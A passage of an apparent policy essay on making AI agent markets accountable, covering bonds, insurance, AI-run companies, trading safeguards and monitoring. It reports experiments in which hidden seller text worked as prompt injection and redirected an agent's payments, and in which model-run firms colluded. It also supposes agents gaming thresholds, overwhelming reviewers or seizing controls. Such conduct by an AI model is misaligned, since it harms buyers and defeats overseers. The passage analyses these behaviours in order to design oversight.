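| Tornado Cash's pools | Nothing | The Treasury could not block the programs as property |

The three cases don't conflict, because the courts answered different legal questions. The Fifth Circuit decided only whether Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were property, not whether Tornado Cash was an organisation. Together, the cases suggest that a court could treat sellers in an agent market as partners if they pool their fees and vote on the rules. The four firms in the newsletter case probably aren't partners, because they only buy from and sell to one another and own no business together.

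Tornado Cash also shows how a developer could put a market beyond anyone's control. Nobody can repair software that can't be changed, so a legislature could reasonably treat giving up control of a dangerous program as careless in itself. The developers would then answer for that decision, even if no one could answer for what the program did later.

### Bonds and staked assets

A bond gives a firm something to lose without settling whether the collective is a person. The firm deposits money before it starts work and forfeits it if its work causes a specified harm. This addresses the judgment-proof problem, provided the bond is large enough. Taking care pays for the firm only if:

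reduction in the chance of a loss × amount at stake ≥ cost of care

A $100,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a loss by 4 percentage points is financially worthwhile for a firm only if it has at least $2.5 million at stake ($100,000 ÷ 0.04). The firm with $0.5 million in assets is $2 million short of that.

A bond of that size would motivate the firm but repay only a quarter of a $10 million loss. If tying up money costs 5% a year, a $2.5 million bond would also cost the firm $125,000 a year, more than the precautions it is meant to encourage. Some careful small firms could not afford that. They might pay a bonding company to guarantee the money, but the bonding company would then bear the risk and have to check their precautions.

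Blockchains already use a version of this called staking. Validators, who check new entries on the Ethereum blockchain, must each put up at least 32 units of its currency, which the court in the Lido case valued at more than $99,000 in November 2024. They risk losing it if they approve entries dishonestly or incorrectly.

Such a penalty works well when the breach is easy to detect. A computer could check that D had delivered an analysis, but it might be months before anyone noticed that the revenue figure came from a withdrawn filing. A bond in an agent market would have to stay locked for at least that long after each job. Any forfeited money that exceeds the loss should go to a public fund, as with the payments in Holmström's scheme.

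Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, goes further by proposing AI agents that have no human sponsor. A new agent has no assets, so it would stake its reputation, a public score based on past work, and its score would fall if it defaulted. This could deter an agent that expects plenty of future business, but it would not compensate anyone for the default. Xu would also let agents issue their own identities, so an agent with a ruined score might start again under a new identity. Other traders would have to distrust every newcomer to prevent this.

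### Who sets the figure when nobody knows the risk?

The $2.5 million figure depends on knowing that care cuts the chance of a loss by 4 points. In a new market nobody knows this, and the answer changes quickly with the estimate:

| Care costing $100,000 cuts the chance of a $10 million loss by | Amount the firm must have at stake |
|---|---|
| 4 points | $2.5 million |
| 2 points | $5 million |
| 1 point | $10 million |
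| 0.5 points | $20 million |

In the last row, the firm shouldn't take the precaution, because it would spend $100,000 to prevent an expected loss of $50,000. Having the full loss at stake is therefore enough to give a firm a reason to take every worthwhile precaution. A cautious regulator could set the bond at the largest plausible loss without estimating how much precautions would help.

But the largest plausible loss may be just as hard to estimate. As the newsletter case shows, a job's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Bonds of $10 million would also shut small firms out of most agent markets.

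A market operator has the best view of failed jobs, but it earns fees from sellers and may set bonds too low in order to attract them. If it also sells its own components, it may set bonds too high in order to keep rivals out. An insurer has a better incentive because it loses its own money when it underestimates a risk, but it needs past claims to work from. Until there are enough claims, it is probably most practical for a regulator to set a minimum bond and for the operator to limit what each component can be used for in proportion to its bond. For example, a component with a small bond could supply figures for a client's private use, but not for a report that thousands of investors will read. The limits could rise as evidence accumulates.

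### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Many countries make drivers buy insurance because most drivers could not pay for a serious injury themselves. A similar rule for agent markets would provide far more money for victims than a bond would. Whether it also encouraged care would depend on what the insurer could observe.

If a firm spends $100,000 a year on a precaution that cuts its annual chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 1%, the price of full cover should fall from $500,000 a year to $100,000, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The firm gets that $400,000 saving only if the insurer can verify the precaution. Otherwise, the insurer must charge the same price whether or not the firm takes it. A firm that earned only $100,000 a year before these costs would close even with the lower premium. That is the right result, because the precaution and the remaining expected harm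 together cost $200,000 a year.

Insurers have reason to hesitate because when many components run on the same language model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If a government made cover compulsory while insurers refused to sell it, it would in effect ban the activity.

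The American nuclear industry spreads such a loss among reactor operators. Each must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to the rest. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. Of all existing schemes, this comes closest to giving a market as a whole something to lose. In an agent market, a similar scheme would give C's owner a reason to ask what D does with duplicate entries.

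Some victims will never find out which component harmed them. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by motor insurers, compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund for agent markets could raise its money through a charge on every job.

The fund could face a large loss before it had collected enough to cover it. In the earlier market, a charge of $100 per report covers a $10 million loss from one report in 100,000. If the market sells 20,000 reports a year, the charge raises $2 million, enough to cover one such loss every five years. But there is about an 18% chance of a loss in the first year, when the fund would hold at most $2 million. The fund would therefore need a reserve, its own insurance or permission to borrow. A flat charge also costs careful and careless firms the same, so it would have to vary with each firm's record to improve their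 behaviour.

### Shell companies, absent owners and punishing software

A firm could try to escape all this by putting each risky agent in its own almost empty company. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each A-corp would cost money, and that splitting a business into many companies would make it harder to run. This is not very reassuring, because a company that consists of software is easy to divide, and estimates by Ringleb and Wiggins suggest that firms have used this tactic before.

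New York's highest court considered such an arrangement in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi owner had allegedly split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. One cab severely injured a pedestrian. The court held that low insurance was not by itself a reason to make the owner pay, and that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. An A-corp's minimum capital would matter in the same way. If it were $10,000, a firm could lawfully put up only that amount while risking a $10 million loss.

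A related objection is that owners would use the A-corp to escape blame. Arbel and colleagues would let owners keep limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what is in the company. They answer that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they mix the company's money with their own, use the company to hide fraud or leave it with inadequate funds. An owner who negligently built a harmful system, or ordered the wrongful act, would also remain personally liable. If these rules proved too weak, legislatures could remove limited liability. This answers the objection for careless owners, but the victims of a poorly funded A-corp would still go unpaid if its owner had been careful.

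Others think that punishing software makes no sense. Xu writes that an agent cannot be "imprisoned or fined in any meaningful way". Arbel and colleagues respond that a penalty only has to make the agent's goal harder to reach, even if it doesn't hurt. They argue that a system that already considers costs when it plans will consider fines as well. They leave open whether such systems feel anything.

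Their response works best for a capable agent with long-term goals. An agent whose only task is to finish a job by Friday has no use for money after that. Component C copies figures from tables and plans nothing, so a fine can influence it only through its owner. Arbel and colleagues also concede that if an A-corp's AI managers have different goals from its human owner, the owner may take out all the money and close the company. The managers would then have had little of their own to lose.

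The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms, and argues that they would be useful mainly for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues think governments could instead control access to American markets and computing power. Letting AI systems accumulate property is also dangerous, since a system that behaves well while weak might not once it is rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and confiscate registered assets, whereas an outlawed system would look for less visible ones. This is a reasonable argument for registration, but it assumes that courts would act before an A-corp became too powerful to confront.

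### Where legislatures stood in 2026

In October 2026, Argentina's government was considering legal recognition for AI-run corporations, according to Franklin and Rachman. The effect of such a law on accountability would depend mostly on details such as whether each company needed a human owner and how much money or insurance it had to hold. Without such requirements, the law could produce the empty companies that critics fear.

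By contrast, the American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that Europe consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but in 2020 it took the view that AI systems have no legal personality.

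A ban on AI personhood doesn't necessarily rule out an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI systems running it. Other rules may be a bigger obstacle. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Other kinds of company are more flexible, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing law lets software control some of them.

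Wyoming and Tennessee recognise DAOs that register with the state, including those that make decisions through an algorithm. Wyoming can treat such a DAO as a limited liability company. Under the Lido ruling, members of an unregistered DAO risk paying all its debts, so limited liability gives groups a strong reason to register. Legislatures could create the same incentive for groups that run AI agents by offering limited liability only to those that name their owners and hold enough insurance.

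Countries usually recognise one another's companies, so a firm could register its riskiest component wherever the requirements were lowest. Arbel and colleagues would have countries recognise foreign A-corps only if they met minimum standards, but expect agreement on those standards to be slow. Without waiting for that agreement, a market operator can demand the same bond from every seller, wherever the seller's company is registered, and hold the money in a country whose courts the victims can use.

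## Building oversight into the market before harm occurs

A bond changes what a firm stands to lose, but it doesn't help anyone predict where a failure will occur. An operator can do more before harm happens, without needing a theory of what any component intended. It can change the rules that components follow, control how components and their results enter and leave the market, and monitor the messages and payments between them. Before the false financial report went out, the operator could have added a column for withdrawn filings, checked the revenue figure as the report left the market, or noticed that many reports relied on the same chain of suppliers and tested that chain.

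### Four layers of safeguards

The fullest proposal of this kind comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who arrange their safeguards in four layers.

| Layer | Main measures | What it could have done about the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Verified owners, limited permissions, fees for harm to others, automatic pauses | Made every supplier mark withdrawn filings |
| Minimum standards for components | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, readable records | Very little, since all four components would probably have passed |
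| Monitoring | Maps of who trades with whom, staged attacks, trained human overseers | Tested the whole chain with a corrected filing |
| Outside regulation | Liability, common standards, insurance, agreements between countries | Obliged somebody to check reports before selling them |

The proposal assumes that every measure will sometimes fail, and relies on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one harmful event in ten. If the failures are independent, only one harmful event in 10,000 gets past all four layers. If every layer relies on the same language model and that model has a blind spot, almost one in ten could get past them all. Independence will be hard to achieve, because the proposal uses AI systems to judge finished work, watch traffic and stage attacks. A market operator would at least need to buy the AI systems it uses for these checks from a different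 developer than the one that supplies its sellers.

### Verified owners and conditions of entry

Under the proposal, no agent may trade until the operator has linked it to a legal owner. Agents sign their messages with cryptographic keys, as in Audita, and a central directory links each key to the verified identity of the person or company that owns the agent. Agents created by other agents need the same link. The household assistant that made seventeen copies of itself would have had to register all of them under the householder's name.

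With this link in place, a seller can't escape a ruined reputation by taking a new identity, and the operator can revoke an agent's credentials, freeze the money it has staked and mark its past transactions for investigation. However, a signature proves only which key signed a message. A thief may have used the key, and the registered owner may be a company with no assets.

The operator also limits what each agent can do. An agent registers for a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software gives it only the tools and databases needed for that role. Component C could then read filings but not make payments, so an attacker who took control of C could do less damage. This would not have prevented the false report, because C had permission to copy figures from filings.

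The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, which must resist manipulation by other agents, run inside its own restricted environment and keep records an auditor can follow. The operator retests agents as better tests become available. Reliable shutdown is harder in a market than in a single firm, because an agent may already have passed parts of its task to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated sub-task, so that an overseer who stops one agent can also stop the work it has started elsewhere, and restart everything safely if the alarm was false.

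Finally, they would separate the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Data would come in through approved connections, and a person would approve actions with outside effects, such as running code, moving money or sending messages to outsiders. They concede that this conflicts with the market's purpose, because the market is valuable only if its results affect the outside world. Any channel that lets out useful reports could also let out harmful ones. They suggest starting with narrow uses that are easy to control, and testing several market designs before loosening the restrictions.

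### Charging for harm to outsiders

Economists have long recommended taxing activities according to the harm they impose on others. This is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to a database that many agents search. If one agent fills the database with near-duplicates, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. The operator would charge a fee for each new entry based on how closely it resembles verified entries already there. An entry that is 95% redundant would incur a high fee, while a new, verifiable entry would incur a low one.

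Suppose a pure duplicate costs other agents 2 cents in total, and an agent gains 1 cent from each entry it adds. Without a fee, agents add duplicates, and the market loses a cent each time. Now suppose the fee is 2 cents multiplied by the share of the entry that is redundant. An agent would lose money by adding an entry that is 95% redundant, because the fee would be 1.9 cents, but would still profit from one that is 10% redundant, where the fee would be 0.2 cents.

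But similarity is sometimes a poor measure of value. A company's corrected accounts may repeat nearly everything in the original except one revenue figure, so the fee would be highest for the document that could have prevented the newsletter readers' loss. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes harmless or even useful, and that each kind of problem would need its own estimate of what information is worth.

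They also suggest a very small charge on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. It would discourage agents from flooding one another with offers or probing for weaknesses, which cost almost nothing today. They warn that such charges have drawbacks. For example, a flat charge also falls on useful messages, such as D asking B whether a filing is still valid. An operator could exempt such checks, but agents would then have a reason to disguise other traffic as checks.

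Both charges work only for harm that somebody can measure when it happens, which excludes the loss from the false report.

### The market access rule

Finance has tested several of these tools on real markets. American stock exchanges accept orders only through brokers, but by 2010 some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this practice. It gave the example of a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, which could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes before anyone noticed a problem.

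The broker was already legally responsible for all trading under its identifier. The new rule added duties that apply before any order reaches the exchange:

- Automatic controls must block orders that exceed a set credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes.
- The broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's promise, although it may assign some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to carry them out.
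- The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

None of these duties depends on a trading program's goal. An agent market could copy the arrangement by making whoever connects a component responsible for everything it sends, and by building the limits into the connection. The rule is easier to enforce in share trading because every order has to go through a broker to reach an exchange, while agents that can find one another on the open internet don't have to go through an intermediary.

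### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had also moved the function that signaled to the program when an order was complete, without retesting the program.

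When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading, so other investors also got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

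Several of Knight's safeguards failed, though they looked adequate on paper. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. Staff had to watch the main monitoring screen, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

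The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the market access rule. That was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake, so it already had a strong financial incentive to prevent it. Strict liability, bonds and insurance all aim to create that incentive, but this case shows that it is sometimes not enough. A regulator that tested the $2 million limit in advance would have found the fault before it caused a loss.

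The SEC also criticised Knight for having no check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Agent markets need a similar comparison. A spending limit or a cap on messages would stop a flood of orders like Knight's, but the false financial report was a single document of ordinary size. To catch it, somebody would have had to compare the outgoing revenue figure with the latest filing.

### Do trading halts calm a market?

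A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when some measure passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues propose triggering one when agents suddenly trade much faster, when one group takes over a scarce resource, or when agents create new tools at an unusual rate. The response would start small, with higher charges or speed limits for particular agents, and could escalate to pausing all non-essential activity. Normal trading would resume once somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

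The best-known success of a circuit breaker is the five-second pause that ended the steepest fall of the 2010 Flash Crash. China had a much worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when it closed after less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility.

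One explanation is the magnet effect. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares this afternoon, and the market has fallen 6%. If it falls another percentage point, trading will stop and the investor will be stuck with the shares overnight. So the investor sells now, as do others in the same position, and their selling causes the halt they wanted to avoid.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market that has a circuit breaker with one that does not. In the market with the breaker, volatility rose sharply and a halt became more likely as prices approached the threshold. Their analysis of market data supported the model. MIT Sloan adds that the breaker generally lowered prices in the model. But Chen and colleagues conclude that a breaker can make investors as a whole either better or worse off, so their results are not a case against every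 halt.

One safeguard can also strengthen the pull towards another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their daily upper price limit. On one measure, the pull towards that limit was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3 percentage points of triggering a market-wide trading halt.

Basing a halt on how volatile prices are, instead of how far they have fallen, may weaken its side effects, as the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts. A short pause for one group of agents should also frighten fewer participants than a halt that lasts all day.

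Agents that sell services could also rush to act before a pause, even though they have no falling shares to sell. If the operator pauses the market at 10,000 jobs a minute, an agent with a deadline has a reason to submit its work early once traffic reaches 9,000. The operator could weaken this incentive by automatically extending deadlines during a pause.

### Watching the network of trades

A circuit breaker reacts to totals, such as the number of jobs per minute, but a map of the network can reveal problems that don't show up in totals. Each component is a point on the map, and each job or payment is a line between two points. If 600 of 1,000 financial reports depend on one component, a mistake in it could affect all 600, even though its own traffic looks normal. The map can also show money moving in a circle among supposedly independent firms, which may be a sign of collusion.

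Tomašev and colleagues would use the same map to look for intelligence cores, especially when a group's abilities improve suddenly while it gathers resources. Existing methods for finding such groups come mostly from the study of human social networks. But agents can copy themselves or vanish after finishing a task, so the operator would have to keep updating which points on the map belong to the same owner.

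A map is most useful for deciding what to test. It doesn't show whether the work was right, since the line from B to C would look the same whether B sent the corrected filing or the withdrawn one. An operator can't test every combination of 1,000 components, but it can use the map to find the fifty chains that carry the most work and try each with a corrected filing, a missing page or a false instruction.

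### An experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish and live music, and got no value from a purchase that lacked either. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. The researchers ran each experiment five times and measured the total value customers received minus the prices they paid.

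When a perfect search tool gave each agent the three most suitable businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the total fell by 4.3% for customers using GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Response speed mattered far more than it should have. Customers' agents chose the first offer in 60–100% of cases and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sellers in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their work. A seller that spent an extra second checking for withdrawn filings might lose the job.

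The operator could probably fix this by holding all offers for a few seconds and then delivering them together. The leading models showed little preference for any position when they read a list of search results, so they might also compare a batch of offers more fairly. Bansal and colleagues did not test this remedy.

The study also tested dishonest advertising. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, and others hid text in their descriptions that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. One such text falsely claimed that the FBI was investigating competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, while the hidden text often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. Both models are now more than a year old, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. The large gap between them still supports a minimum standard for entry to the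 market, because anyone who deals with an easily fooled agent can profit from fraud.

### Written bans and enforced penalties against collusion

*Institutional AI* compared a written ban with automatic penalties as ways to prevent collusion. Two companies run by language models sold the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than the other. Each round, they chose how much of each product to make. They could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits. Companies in this position can raise their profits by dividing the market, with each selling mainly one product and leaving the other to its rival.

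The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using three models in six pairings. In the first, no rule forbade collusion. In the second, each company's instructions banned it. In the third, a simple program checked the public sales figures for signs of a divided market and applied a published list of penalties. A company first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A persistent offender could lose access to the market for several rounds. Companies that returned to normal competition could earn credits towards smaller fines.

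| Result | No rule | Written ban | Automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two companies running GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. The program did not have to establish that the companies had agreed on anything, so this is the most direct evidence that oversight can work without finding intent.

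Collusion stops being profitable when the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the extra profit. If dividing the market earns a company an extra $100 a round and the program catches it one time in four, the penalty has to be at least $400. In practice, the threat alone was not enough, since the program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The experiment's design may make the result look somewhat better than it is. The program penalised companies for the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion, such as one company dominating a product, so companies could have improved their scores by avoiding those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests that competition did increase, but the fines account for part of that fall. The experiment also had only two companies in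 a very simple market, and the researchers concede that real firms might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

### Too much work for human reviewers

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal, starting with its reliance on people to approve important actions. If a market produces 100,000 results a day and a proper review of each takes five minutes, the operator needs more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. A capable group of agents might also deliberately flood the reviewers with requests or learn to persuade them.

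Reviewing a random 1% of results would take only about ten people and would quickly reveal common faults, because a mistake that occurs in one report out of a hundred would appear in the sample about ten times a day. But a single disastrous report would have a 99% chance of not being reviewed. Reviewers should spend most of their time on results that many people will rely on, whatever the price of the job.

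The proposal includes AI judges, which could read everything. They would need protection from the tricks that fooled the buyers' agents in Microsoft's experiment. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply and test the judges.

### Safer components cost more

Careful components may still lose business to careless ones, as the two versions of D could. Tomašev and colleagues propose certificates that let safer components charge more. Certificates should work when mistakes hurt the customer, as when a business buys accounting software for its own use. They work less well when mistakes hurt outsiders, because the customer has less reason to pay for safety. The newsletter's publisher, for example, might not pay extra for a certified parser if its readers bear the loss.

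A minimum standard that binds every seller protects outsiders from harm better than an optional certificate, because no seller can undercut the rest by skipping the check. But small firms must be able to afford to comply, or a few large ones will take over the market. Tomašev and colleagues would adjust disclosure duties to a firm's size for this reason.

### Gamed thresholds and captured operators

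If the operator pauses any agent that makes more than 1,000 requests a minute, agents will learn to make 999. Tomašev and colleagues say the operator should change its measures often and keep the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do. The penalties in *Institutional AI*, however, were effective partly because every company could read the rules and see how to return to good standing. A firm can't easily challenge a fine under a rule it has never seen, and an operator could use secret rules against sellers it dislikes. A sensible compromise is to publish what is forbidden and the penalties, but not which jobs the operator will inspect or which statistics it will check in a given week.

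The operator may also misuse its position. Whoever controls the directory of identities can expel a competitor by revoking its credentials. The conflicts of interest that could distort an operator's bond requirements could also make it lenient towards its biggest sellers and its own components. Tomašev and colleagues add that a powerful group of agents might take over the controls and use them against others. They call for several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene, but leave open how to keep those bodies honest. At a minimum, the operator should not be able to dismiss its auditor or edit the log after an incident.

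### Business that moves to unsupervised markets

Supervision in one market can push risky work into another. If checks and fees add $100 to the price of a $500 report and the customer sees no difference in quality, they may buy it from a market without checks. The SEC gave this risk as one reason for applying the same access rule to every American exchange. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements so that dangerous agents find no safe havens, but countries would first have to agree on what to require and how to verify it.

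A government can supervise what happens inside its borders without waiting for such an agreement. It could require anyone who sells financial reports to its residents to verify the figures, wherever the components traded. It could also require banks to refuse payments from agents with no registered owner. Neither rule would cover a group of agents that trades only with other agents abroad and pays in cryptocurrency, or harms that involve no sale, such as an attack on a computer network.

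### Singapore's framework and the American standards initiative

Governments have so far asked for much less than the four layers contain. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, was one of the first government documents devoted to AI agents. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, decide which actions need a person's approval, test agents before and after release, and train the people who use them. It also recommends giving agents identities linked to a responsible person or department.

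When several firms are involved, the framework advises them to specify in their contracts who is responsible for what. Following that advice might have led A's owner to ask which supplier would check for withdrawn filings. But the framework is voluntary, and its advice is for organisations that deploy agents. It doesn't require anyone to test how components from unrelated firms behave together.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST has no power to regulate companies, so the initiative requires nothing of them. It supports common protocols and research on agents' security and on how an agent can prove its identity and its authority to act. That work could provide the technical basis for a directory of owners. Somebody else would have to make registration compulsory, pay for the monitoring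 and decide which harms to charge for.

### Checks that an outsider could make

A written policy is weak evidence that oversight works. Knight's staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the market access rule, largely by listing them and confirming that each did what it was designed to do. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate which, through a drafting error, confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, treats regular tests of the controls as the basis for that certificate. An auditor, journalist or insurer with limited access to an agent market could ask for similar tests:

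1. **Trace a job.** Pick a finished job at random and ask for the legal owner of every component that worked on it, including any agents that those components created. The operator should be able to answer within hours.
2. **Plant a mistake.** Send a withdrawn filing through the busiest chains and record where, if anywhere, somebody stops it. If 300 varied and realistic tests all succeed, the true failure rate for mistakes of that kind is probably below 1%. Ten successful tests would leave room for a failure rate of about 26%.
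3. **Exceed a limit.** In a safe copy of the market, push an account past its limit and see whether activity stops without human help. Knight's $2 million limit would have failed this test.
4. **Stop an agent.** Shut down one component and measure how long the tasks it has delegated keep running.
5. **Follow the warnings.** Take last month's automatic alerts and find out who read each one and what they did about it.
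6. **Look just below the thresholds.** If penalties start at 1,000 requests a minute and an unusual number of agents make between 980 and 999, they have probably learned the rule.
7. **Compare the sources of bad news.** Count how many failures the operator found itself and how many it learned about from victims. A high share from victims suggests that the monitoring is looking in the wrong places.
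8. **Read the response to the last failure.** Ten months before its great loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk mistakenly used test data. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders.
9. **Check who gets punished.** Compare penalties for the operator's own components and its largest customers with penalties for small sellers that did the same thing.
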